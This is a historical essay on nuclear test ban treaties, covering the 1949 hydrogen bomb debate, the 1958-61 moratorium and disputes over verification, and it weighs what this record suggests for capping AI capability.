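# Nuclear test bans as limits on weapon sophistication, and what they suggest for capping AI capability

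## What a nuclear test tells a weapon designer

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn how a nuclear device performs, or how its blast and radiation affect ships, buildings and equipment. The United States carried out the first in New Mexico in July 1945, and there have been more than 2,000 since. Three treaties restrict testing. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits underground tests by the United States and Russia (originally the Soviet Union) to 150 kilotons, the energy released by 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. Most states observe it, though it has never entered into force.

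Test ban treaties are a form of qualitative arms control, which limits how advanced weapons may become. They don't require any country to give up warheads. Arms control more often limits numbers. In 1997, for example, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed that the United States and Russia come down to 1,000 warheads each, a proposal that the Arms Control Association summarised in *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*. In *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, Richard Garwin (1997), a physicist and consultant to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, called the 1996 test ban treaty an obstacle to "qualitative vertical proliferation", meaning the addition of new or heavily modified types of weapon to existing arsenals. The treaty's preamble states the same aim, to constrain the "development and qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons, as Zia Mian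 notes in *A step toward what?* (2016). Limits on quality and limits on numbers don't bring each other about. When the Cold War ended, long after they had signed two test treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other, according to Carl Robichaud in the magazine Asterisk.

People who want to limit artificial intelligence have a reason to study the record of nuclear test bans. Developers have published the trained parameters of strong AI models (open-weight models), and users everywhere have copied them. No agreement can recall the copies, so that level of capability will stay public. A cap could still target the training of more capable systems, and the test bans look like a precedent because governments negotiated them after the knowledge behind a basic atomic bomb had spread. Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview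 Philanthropy, points to a second similarity, which is that nuclear weapons depend on scarce material and AI most likely depends on scarce computing power. How far the precedent applies depends first on how much a weapon designer can do without a test.

### The categories of weapon

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, produced two types. The gun-type bomb, used on Hiroshima, drove two pieces of highly enriched uranium together with a propellant. The implosion bomb, used on Nagasaki, compressed its fissile material with high explosive. Both were crude by later standards. They weighed 8,000 and 9,000 pounds and yielded about 13 and 20 kilotons, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002).

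A boosted weapon is a fission weapon that uses a small amount of fusion fuel to increase its efficiency. In a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion (the primary) sets off a fusion stage (the secondary).

The main advantage of boosted and thermonuclear weapons over simpler ones is that a state gets far more destructive power from the same stock of fissile material and the same force of aircraft and missiles. It can also make more weapons from that stock, so limiting their sophistication indirectly limits their number to some extent. The Academy's committee made this point in 2002 with India and Pakistan in mind, when both were at an early stage of weapon development.

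### Confidence without an explosion

A typical American weapon has some 4,000 parts, and engineers can check nearly all of them on the bench. They can also drop a bomb or launch a missile with an inert warhead and follow every component up to the moment of firing. The exception is what Garwin calls the nuclear physics package. Experiments that stop short of a chain reaction give partial information about it, but only a nuclear explosion shows whether fission leads to boosting and the primary then drives the secondary as the designers calculated.

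Garwin lists a dozen purposes for which states have set off nuclear explosions. Designers used them to prove a new idea, to develop a model, to verify that the production version worked like the prototype, and to see whether a weapon would still work in extreme cold or with old components. They also had to show that an accidental detonation of the high explosive would not produce a significant nuclear yield. Some tests served basic physics or civil engineering projects. Most tests gave designers confidence in their weapons, and how much confidence a state can have without testing depends heavily on the type of weapon.

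Garwin ranked the categories for a state that builds weapons in secret and never tests them. The 2002 committee assessed much the same list, and both sets of judgments appear side by side below.

| Weapon built without testing | Garwin, 1997 | National Academy of Sciences, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun-type uranium bomb | Reasonable confidence | Within reach of any nation with modest technical competence |
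| First-generation implosion bomb | More difficulty, somewhat less confidence | Some confidence, with the yield uncertain |
| Lighter or more economical implosion bomb | Increasing uncertainty | A much lighter version possible, with less confidence again |
| Boosted weapon | Still greater uncertainty | Confined to states that already have it, unless one of them passes on a weapon or a precise design |
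| Two-stage thermonuclear weapon | Very little confidence | Confined in the same way |

Garwin and the committee agree closely at the two ends of the range, but Garwin is more sceptical about the middle. He grants that a state could make an implosion bomb without a test, but thinks that "real organizations of real people" would not put much trust in a stockpile of them. The committee applied the phrase "reasonable confidence" to simple implosion designs as well as to the gun type. Part of the disagreement is about whose confidence counts. An air force planning around hundreds of warheads wants to know that nearly all will work, but a small state that wants to frighten a neighbour may settle for a good chance that one will. The committee noted that other countries might set a lower standard than the United States does.

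Its other reason for optimism was that the tools had improved. The calculators of 1944 managed three multiplications a second. The mainframes on which American designers worked out much of the present stockpile, in the 1970s and early 1980s, did ten million operations a second, and a personal computer in 2000 did a billion. With modern computers and declassified information, a competent state might build something like the Mark 7, an American bomb of 1951 that weighed 1,800 pounds, without testing. Mian points out that the United States had already carried out fourteen tests, not counting those of 1945, before the series in which it tested the Mark 7. Half a century later, a state could hope to reach by calculation what had once taken a test programme. Test bans do nothing to stop this kind of progress, but the committee did not expect it to extend to boosted weapons.

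States with large arsenals face the same uncertainty about new designs, but they can maintain the ones they have already tested. The Academy's 2012 update, which the Union of Concerned Scientists summarised in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), found that the United States could keep its stockpile reliable without nuclear explosions. Garwin argues that no military would replace a warhead it trusts with an untested one it trusts less, and that radically new ideas, such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, could not be developed without testing. Mian is less sure that this restrains the established powers, which have continued to design warheads with the help of simulation.

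An earlier National Academy of Sciences report, *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), considered how quickly states could rebuild nuclear weapons if every warhead in the world were gone. The committee estimated that in an emergency the nuclear-weapon states, and probably a dozen or more others, might need only a few months to make twelve simple fission bombs, even if they had made no effort to stay ready. Making a hundred lightweight thermonuclear weapons with modern safety devices might take several years, even for a state that had worked to maintain the ability. The two estimates differ in the number of weapons as well as the type, so they do not isolate the effect of sophistication. They do explain why the committee preferred to speak of "prohibiting" nuclear weapons rather than "eliminating" them: the knowledge, it wrote, "cannot be erased from the human mind".

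### How far the basic bomb had spread

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima used a gun design that had never been tested in a nuclear explosion. The Los Alamos scientists had few doubts about it, but they had real doubts about the implosion design, which was tested in New Mexico three weeks earlier. In June 1945, more than a month before the first nuclear explosion, a group of Manhattan Project scientists led by the Nobel laureate James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the new weapon in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. Mian observes that the group nowhere considered the possibility that the bomb might not go off.

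South Africa, a state of moderate means, later went from design to stockpile without a nuclear test explosion. Between 1979 and 1989 it completed six gun-type uranium weapons and had enough material for a seventh. Its engineers relied on computer codes and on trials that produced no nuclear yield, and their weapons were significantly smaller and lighter than the Hiroshima bomb. The government dismantled all six and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states renounce nuclear weapons.

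Israel's case is less clear because it has never declared its arsenal, so outsiders have little evidence of how advanced its weapons are. Robichaud dates its first bomb, built in secret, to 1967. Thirty years later, Garwin still counted Israel among the states that outsiders believed to have weapons, or components ready for assembly, and that had seen no advantage in an explosive test. The case is good evidence that a state may choose to rely on an undeclared and apparently untested arsenal for decades, but poor evidence about which categories of weapon such a state can master.

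Both countries had governments and budgets behind them. In the spring of 1964 Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, set out to learn how much people could do with just a library. US intelligence analysts had worried for years about which "fourth country" would get the bomb after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. After France did so in 1960, they worried about an indefinite "Nth country". Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to act as the Nth country's design team. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American records, has assembled what is public about the project.

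The team could use only open literature and had to produce a "credible" design with a militarily significant yield, large enough that a few such weapons would give a small nation more influence in its foreign relations. They could get help with unclassified computing. They had to put questions to the supervising committee in writing, because an experienced designer's facial expression might have given something away. They chose plutonium implosion over a gun-type bomb, which they said they could have finished much sooner, because implosion was more efficient and a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the time remarked that this was a natural choice for scientists, but that the rulers of an Nth country might have preferred quick results.

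They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one by the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work. In April 1967 they staged a "hypothetical test". They learned the result only after presenting their work in Washington and at the weapons laboratories. James Frank, the veteran Livermore designer who edited the project's report, then told them the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson remembered being told that the yield would have been of the same order as Hiroshima's. The weapon was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

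In the 1960s, Dobson and Selden designed a fission weapon from published material and thought the design credible without a test, but they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Garwin and the Academy came to much the same view three decades later, even with far better computers available.

The experiment's result calls for some caution. Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it, because Livermore selected its staff strictly and its postdoctoral fellows even more strictly, and these three came from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the physicists of 1943, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. The project ended with a design and a briefing, and nobody built the device.

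### From a design on paper to a weapon

The Nth country would have needed plutonium. The project estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million in the money of the day, plus some $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. Outside the exercise, too, fissile material is the obstacle nearly everyone names first. Making it takes a large industrial effort that other states may well notice, and buying or stealing it also risks discovery. Michael Dennis's list of requirements in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) starts with enriched uranium or plutonium, followed by chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and money. It also includes institutions able to manage a very large construction project.

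Garwin qualifies this argument. By 1997 the world held well over a thousand tons of plutonium, most of it still in spent reactor fuel, and some 2,000 tons of highly enriched uranium. With so much material about, he thought the barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons had become "more legal and political than technical". This fits Robichaud's count, in which about two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge but only nine have one. Robichaud attributes the difference mainly to governments weighing the advantages and disadvantages and deciding against a bomb, under pressure from treaties, sanctions and alliances. On both accounts, published knowledge had spread much further than weapons had, but physical scarcity explains less of that gap than the simpler view suggests.

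Designers' skill also cannot be passed on through publication. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that much of what a bomb-maker knows is tacit. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so it cannot be conveyed in a document. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* adopts their definition. In an article about their argument for The Independent, they describe how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. The assumption was that the bomb would be a detail once someone had the fissile material. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the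 physicists had not taken seriously.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A state that wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) takes up this idea and lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

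The uninvention argument conflicts less than it seems to with the Academy's 1997 committee, which described knowledge of nuclear weapons as indelible and said bombs could be built in a few months. That estimate applies to simple fission bombs. For those, the South African record and the Livermore design support the committee, although Livermore's physicists never had to cast metal or fire explosives, where tacit skill would matter most. The uninvention argument is more persuasive for advanced weapons, where small departures in material or manufacture can spoil the result. The Academy's 2002 committee similarly warned that a state copying someone else's boosted or thermonuclear design might fail merely because it substituted a material or a technique.

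Testing was also one way laboratories maintained such skill. Herbert York, who led the American side in test-ban talks in 1979 and 1980, recalled that opponents of a ban wanted to keep testing partly to preserve a group of experienced designers. If they were right that testing had this effect, a ban gradually erodes designers' skill as well as limiting designs, unless the laboratories find another way to train them.

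### How many tests an advanced warhead took

The United States typically used about six nuclear explosions to develop each new model of weapon. France reportedly used about 22, a figure Garwin takes from the historian Robert Norris. These are averages, and a wholly new concept would have needed additional explosions for the physics alone.

Most American nuclear tests were related to weapon design and development. Mian counts 890 such tests, out of 1,026 American tests and another 28 held jointly with Britain. That is 84 to 87 percent, depending on whether the total includes the joint tests. Few tests were for checking old warheads, since the nuclear-weapon states have always done most of their maintenance without explosions. Mian suggests that if no state had ever tested, the world might still have had nuclear-armed states and thousands of warheads, but probably no hydrogen bombs.

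A test ban is easier to police when a weapon takes repeated tests to develop. A state can build gun-type bombs without testing them, which leaves seismologists nothing to record. The 2002 committee judged that an inexperienced state would have to test repeatedly at yields well above a kiloton to develop boosted weapons, and the state could not count on hiding explosions of that size.

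## The attempt to stop before the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1954

In October 1949 two American physicists, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed a limit on nuclear weapons that relied on this need for repeated tests. The Soviet Union had exploded its first fission bomb two months earlier, but neither superpower had a hydrogen bomb or even a design it could trust. A ban on hydrogen bombs would therefore have let both countries keep all the weapons they had.

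The proposal came out of an argument about how the United States should respond to the Soviet test. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body with five members, ran the American nuclear programme. On 5 October one of them, Lewis Strauss, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, which its supporters called the Super. He had in mind talent and money on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and administrators chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Eight of them met in Washington on the last weekend of October.

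### The committee's two annexes

The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, but its members supported other improvements to nuclear weapons. In the same report, they asked the commission to study how it could produce more fissile material, called for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, and strongly favoured boosted bombs if tests planned for 1951 went well.

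The committee singled out the Super because its explosive power had no upper limit. Once a fission bomb ignited the fusion fuel, adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would make the explosion bigger. The committee expected a bomb that an aircraft could carry to have some hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing bombs and to devastate hundreds of square miles. Commissioners used a lower figure in their own memorandum to President Truman, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, but still wrote of obliterating 100 square miles or more. The committee thought smaller hydrogen bombs were possible but saw no chance that they would be an economical alternative to fission weapons. It was wrong about this, as the thermonuclear warheads in later arsenals were mostly far smaller than the Super and were attractive partly because they were economical.

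The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex that called for an unqualified commitment never to produce the weapon. They were not certain that anyone could build one, or that the Russians would do so within a decade. They argued that if the Soviet Union did build and use a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the meantime, they thought, American restraint would set an example.

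Fermi and Rabi signed a minority annex that condemned the Super in even stronger terms, as "an evil thing considered in any light". They also wanted the president to invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to develop or build such weapons, but they didn't spell out what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused. Mian reads the whole committee as opposed to building the bomb even if the Soviet Union had one. A review in The New York Review of Books of a later book by the historian and former official McGeorge Bundy instead describes a plan to develop the bomb only if the attempt at agreement failed. The committee recorded in the main body of the report that some members wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response, which supports the second reading. The majority's plan would have committed the United States to restraint without requiring anything from the Soviet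 Union in return.

Both groups had to explain themselves in 1954, when the government held hearings on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he testified that the committee had told the commission that its own opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, then conceded that the annex he had signed said "never". Fermi had held the simpler view that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born", according to the hearing record in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002).

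### Checking a pledge without inspectors

The Soviet Union had repeatedly rejected a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority, so any agreement that required inspectors on Soviet soil was unlikely. Fermi and Rabi thought their pledge could work without inspectors. They wrote that even with no "control machinery", it was highly probable that the United States could detect an advanced stage of development leading to a test.

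The committee's technical findings supported this, because the committee thought designers might need many tests to find a workable model or prove that none existed. Explosions of that size would send radioactive debris across borders through the atmosphere, and the United States had just detected a far smaller Soviet explosion from its debris.

A government could still cheat by doing the theory and building a device in secret, up until its first test. Fermi and Rabi answered that the American stock of atomic bombs would provide adequate retaliation in the meantime. A successful test also would not immediately produce a usable weapon. When American officials planned their first test in 1952, they expected the device to weigh about 80 tons, and thought that even if it worked, hydrogen bombs would not enter the stockpile for about another eighteen months.

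Bundy developed the idea more fully in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. He described a "thermonuclear test ban" under which neither government would set off any thermonuclear explosion large enough to enter the international atmosphere. Theoretical work could continue, so neither side would have to trust the other to stop its laboratory work.

One difficulty with such a ban was where to draw the line, because boosted bombs also burn fusion fuel and the committee wanted to test them. Negotiators would have had to decide how much fusion turned a permitted boosted bomb into a forbidden hydrogen bomb, and each side would have had to tell the two apart from the size of an explosion and its debris. The first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in August 1953, would have been hard to classify under almost any definition because it had a single stage and got much of its energy from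 fission.

### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two against the Super. Truman then asked three officials to advise him: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Johnson favoured the weapon and Lilienthal opposed it, and they quarrelled so badly at their first meeting that Acheson negotiated with each separately. Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told the president that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

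On 31 January 1950 the three took a joint recommendation to Truman in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to Bundy's essay, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice". He announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

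Truman's question was a good objection to the majority annex. Acheson could not see why American restraint would lead Stalin to hold back, and Bundy found that Oppenheimer and Conant never gave solid reasons for thinking it would. The question was a weaker objection to the minority annex, since the Soviet ability to build a hydrogen bomb was the reason for seeking a mutual pledge. But nobody presented the pledge to Truman as an option. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and no evidence that Acheson studied their idea.

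Secrecy made this more likely. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could begin, and the scientists who opposed the bomb kept their objections within official channels, where its supporters were lobbying hard. One supporter, Senator Brien McMahon, sent the president a 5,000-word brief. Oppenheimer understood the Fermi–Rabi idea well, but warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan looser than the 1946 proposal would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. Bundy concluded that Truman made the right choice between the two options he was given, but that his advisers should have given him a third.

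### Vannevar Bush and the no-test proposal of 1952

In 1949 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. In March 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable, and the Atomic Energy Commission scheduled a full-scale test for 1 November 1952. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel of five disarmament consultants, chaired by Oppenheimer. They included Vannevar Bush, who had run American scientific research during the war, and Allen Dulles, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. Bundy became the panel's executive secretary, so his later account of the missed chance was partly about his own work.

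The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that Bush raised the idea of a no-test agreement on 6 May. The United States could tell the Soviet Union that it would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. Bush presented this mainly as a way to find out whether Soviet leaders kept their word, since Americans could check compliance without entering Soviet territory. He stressed that he meant it as an illustration, not a firm proposal.

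Bush's idea was practical because it needed no inspection, but John Ferguson, a State Department planner, objected to that feature at once. American diplomats were insisting at the United Nations that disclosure and verification had to come first in any disarmament agreement. Ferguson argued that if the United States now offered an agreement that needed no inspection, many people would conclude that inspection wasn't essential.

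In June the panel questioned outside experts, whose names Bundy left out of the minutes he enclosed with his *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952). The proposal depended on whether the Soviet Union would pursue larger weapons regardless of what the United States did, and the experts disagreed about this. A specialist on the Soviet Union thought it clearly would, and so saw no reason to delay American work. A scientific expert thought American success would strongly stimulate the Soviet effort, and did not believe the Soviet Union would necessarily have gone ahead without it. Bundy warned in his covering letter that he had made the discussion look more definite than it was.

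In the same minutes, two technical experts expected the Soviet Union, if it ever agreed to arms control, to demand far more elaborate verification than the United States would, because Soviet leaders would be more afraid of an agreement with loopholes. The experts were discussing general disarmament, not a test ban. But the proposal's American supporters tended to assume that a ban without inspectors would suit Moscow, and the experts' view suggests that Moscow might have wanted more verification.

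The panel made its full case in a written report around the beginning of September. It argued that a successful American test would prove that a hydrogen bomb was possible and push Soviet scientists to match it, and that debris from the explosion might also give them clues to the design. The United States and its allies had more large cities and other targets suited to such a weapon than the Soviet bloc did. The Soviet Union had less fissile material, so it would gain more from bombs that used it efficiently. The United States could safely wait because of its lead in atomic bombs. Bush also argued to Acheson in person that an outgoing president should not carry out such a test days before an election and leave his successor with the consequences.

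Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, made the main case against postponement. He expected the Soviet Union to use a ban to catch up in the laboratory and then break it by testing. He doubted that the United States could always detect violations from outside, and he expected Moscow to refuse inspectors if they were ever needed. He was right to worry about detection in the long run, because underground testing later made some explosions much harder to identify. He also hoped that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten the Soviet Union into a disarmament agreement, but this depended on a lasting American lead, which the panel thought unlikely.

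By then almost no one in government supported the proposal. Some opponents of the hydrogen bomb had left office, and others had changed their minds once it looked feasible. In October Acheson and the new defence secretary, Robert Lovett, rejected the panel's ideas at the National Security Council. Lovett suggested destroying the papers, and Truman never saw the proposal.

Officials gave more attention to a short delay for the sake of the election. Truman didn't want to order a delay, but let it be known that he would welcome a technical reason for one. An atomic energy commissioner flew to the Pacific to look for such a reason, but found that the weather favoured the original date.

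### The first tests and Nehru's appeal

The American device exploded on Enewetak Atoll on 1 November 1952 with a yield of about 10 megatons, about 500 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission told President-elect Eisenhower that the island used for the test was "missing". The Soviet Union tested its single-stage device in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. In November 1955 it dropped a true two-stage hydrogen bomb from an aircraft.

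Between those two Soviet tests, an American thermonuclear test in the Pacific in March 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. In April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear explosions, even if a halt to production and stockpiling had to wait for a wider settlement. Mian cites the appeal as the start of the demand for a general test ban. Nehru went further than Fermi and Rabi by asking for all tests to stop, but by then the first hydrogen bombs already existed.

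His appeal might still have preserved an important difference, since the United States had tested two-stage weapons by then and the Soviet Union had not. A halt in the spring of 1954, if both sides had kept to it, would have come a year and a half before the Soviet Union tested one. The American government studied a moratorium that spring. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954) weighed the idea against existing policy on the balanced reduction of all armed forces and armaments. Officials were reluctant to separate a test ban from disarmament as a whole, which was much the same obstacle that Ferguson had raised with Bush.

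By late May Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had grown doubtful about a moratorium. As Merchant (1954), an assistant secretary of state, understood it, Dulles thought a halt might handicap American work on missiles and dampen the initiative of American scientists. On 24 June the National Security Council decided against a moratorium for the time being. In October a British official suggested proposing one to the Soviet Union anyway for the propaganda advantage, assuming Moscow would refuse.

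### Would the Soviet Union have agreed?

Bundy called the opportunity for a thermonuclear test ban "then or never" because a ban could keep hydrogen bombs out of the world only if it began before the first test. He faulted the American government for not exploring the idea, but he did not argue that Stalin would have accepted a ban or that one would have lasted. In his article *Crossing the Rubicon*, the historian Barton Bernstein also asked whether there was a missed chance in 1952. His research strengthens the case that officials dismissed the idea without much thought, but it also shows that the idea had little chance in Washington, however the Soviets might have responded.

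Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought Stalin would not have reciprocated American restraint. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness, and continued in either case. Sakharov took no part in Stalin's decisions, but histories of the Soviet programme mostly support him. German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, traced theoretical work on fusion weapons back to 1945 and 1946, and Sakharov had proposed his own layered design by the end of 1948, well before Truman's decision. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, described a programme committed to its own course and thought a favourable Soviet response to a test ban unlikely.

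American decisions still affected the pace of the Soviet program. Goncharov dates the Soviet government's order to build hydrogen bombs to 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that without the American explosion of 1952, the Soviet Union would probably have taken much longer to develop the type of bomb it tested in 1955. Soviet physicists learned from the explosion that a far more powerful design than their own was possible. York also suspected that they learned about the design itself from the fallout, but later research suggests that their equipment wasn't good enough.

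Sakharov's evidence therefore counts heavily against the majority annex, which relied on Stalin following an example, but less against a conditional pledge. If Stalin had refused, or had agreed and then tested, the United States would have lost some time and gone ahead. York estimated that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it could have matched the Soviet programme in time, and its much larger stock of fission bombs would have protected it meanwhile. Bundy accepted this as a technical judgment, but thought that an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have done very heavy political damage to any president who had unilaterally held back. An offer to Moscow would probably have failed, and although the United States could have withstood the military setback, Truman might not have accepted the political damage.

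Stopping became politically harder as the bomb looked more likely to work. In 1949 the committee gave an energetic programme only a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, so a pledge would have meant giving up something that might never work. After March 1951 American officials had a promising design, and soon a test date and a large organisation preparing for it. For about twenty months they had good reason to think the weapon possible and could still have stopped before testing it. Public alarm might have helped Fermi and Rabi or Bush, but it came too late. The 1949 debate was secret, and most people learned what hydrogen bombs could do only from the fallout of 1954.

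## The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

Fallout in 1954 made nuclear testing a public issue, though people objected mainly to contamination rather than to the growing sophistication of warheads. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, even as its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

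### The moratorium of 1958–1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put heavy pressure on the American government to do the same. President Eisenhower personally wanted a halt. In April, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked his disarmament advisers whether they wanted "further refinement of nuclear weapons at the cost of the moral isolation" of their country.

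A White House panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected that by the end of 1958 the United States would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of weapon, but that its smaller and lighter weapons would still have room for improvement. A halt to testing would therefore preserve the American lead but interrupt work on compact warheads. Edward Teller, by then director of the Livermore laboratory, was especially interested in these warheads and opposed the halt.

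That summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how governments could police a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did. Talks on a permanent ban were to begin on 31 October, and all three countries hurried to test before then. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, against 32 the year before. The Soviet Union tested twice more in November and then stopped as well.

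American designers used the pause to study the results of their last safety tests. In June 1959 two of them warned that some warheads in or about to enter the stockpile might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their high explosive. Los Alamos proposed to investigate with hydronuclear experiments, which release little or no nuclear energy. Eisenhower approved them on the understanding that they were not weapon tests. Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, count 35 at Los Alamos and fewer by Livermore in Nevada. The experiments were mainly safety checks, and they led to the modification of at least one stockpiled weapon. Bombs of that type later fell from a B-52 at Palomares in Spain, and the explosive in one of them detonated without any nuclear yield.

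The experiments could not replace testing. Thorn and Westervelt, writing for Los Alamos, said the experiments could contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of new boosted weapons. Another warhead needed a safer design that nobody could prove without a full test, so its production waited until the moratorium ended. Less than a year into the moratorium, much of the testing expertise at Los Alamos had moved to other work. Thorn and Westervelt concluded that a country that depends on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble when it stops testing. Their evidence also supports the case for a ban as a form of arms control, since a complete halt delayed a new warhead and began to weaken the organisation that made warheads.

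No treaty backed the moratorium. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he continued the halt voluntarily. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb two months later, and the Soviet government warned that further French tests might force it to start again. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. President Kennedy's scientific panel had just found no urgent technical need for tests, but he resumed them underground two weeks later and in the atmosphere the following spring. According to a statement in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* file, which called the arrangement a "de facto suspension", the United States must also have been preparing to resume, because it could not otherwise have restarted so quickly.

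### The quarrel over inspections

The talks in Geneva continued into early 1962, and their main difficulty was underground testing. A small underground explosion may leave no debris for other countries to collect, only a seismic signal that resembles an earthquake's. The American government therefore wanted inspectors to visit the site when the instruments were inconclusive.

American confidence in the Geneva network soon faded. In January 1959 the president's scientific advisers announced that new data from underground tests showed small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the question and challenged the figures. They were right to challenge them, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The work was so highly classified that several years passed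 before a review uncovered the error.

Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the air force, calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Another scientist who reviewed the idea thought it impractical, because a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, but he could find no flaw in the theory. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser briefed him on the theory and the faulty earthquake figures. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

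The negotiators meanwhile moved towards a fixed number of inspections a year:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | No constructive reply, in the American view |
| Late 1961 | Continued to require inspections | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10, with Kennedy willing to consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |

By the end, the two sides were perhaps three inspections a year apart, too small a gap to explain the failure by itself. They also disagreed about what inspectors were for. Eisenhower had seen them partly as a way to place qualified observers inside a closed country, and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the British ambassador that the scheme was an attempt to introduce spies. In his memoirs, he explained more specifically that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Kennedy also had limited room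 to compromise, because conservative Republicans in the Senate had long insisted on a system without gaps.

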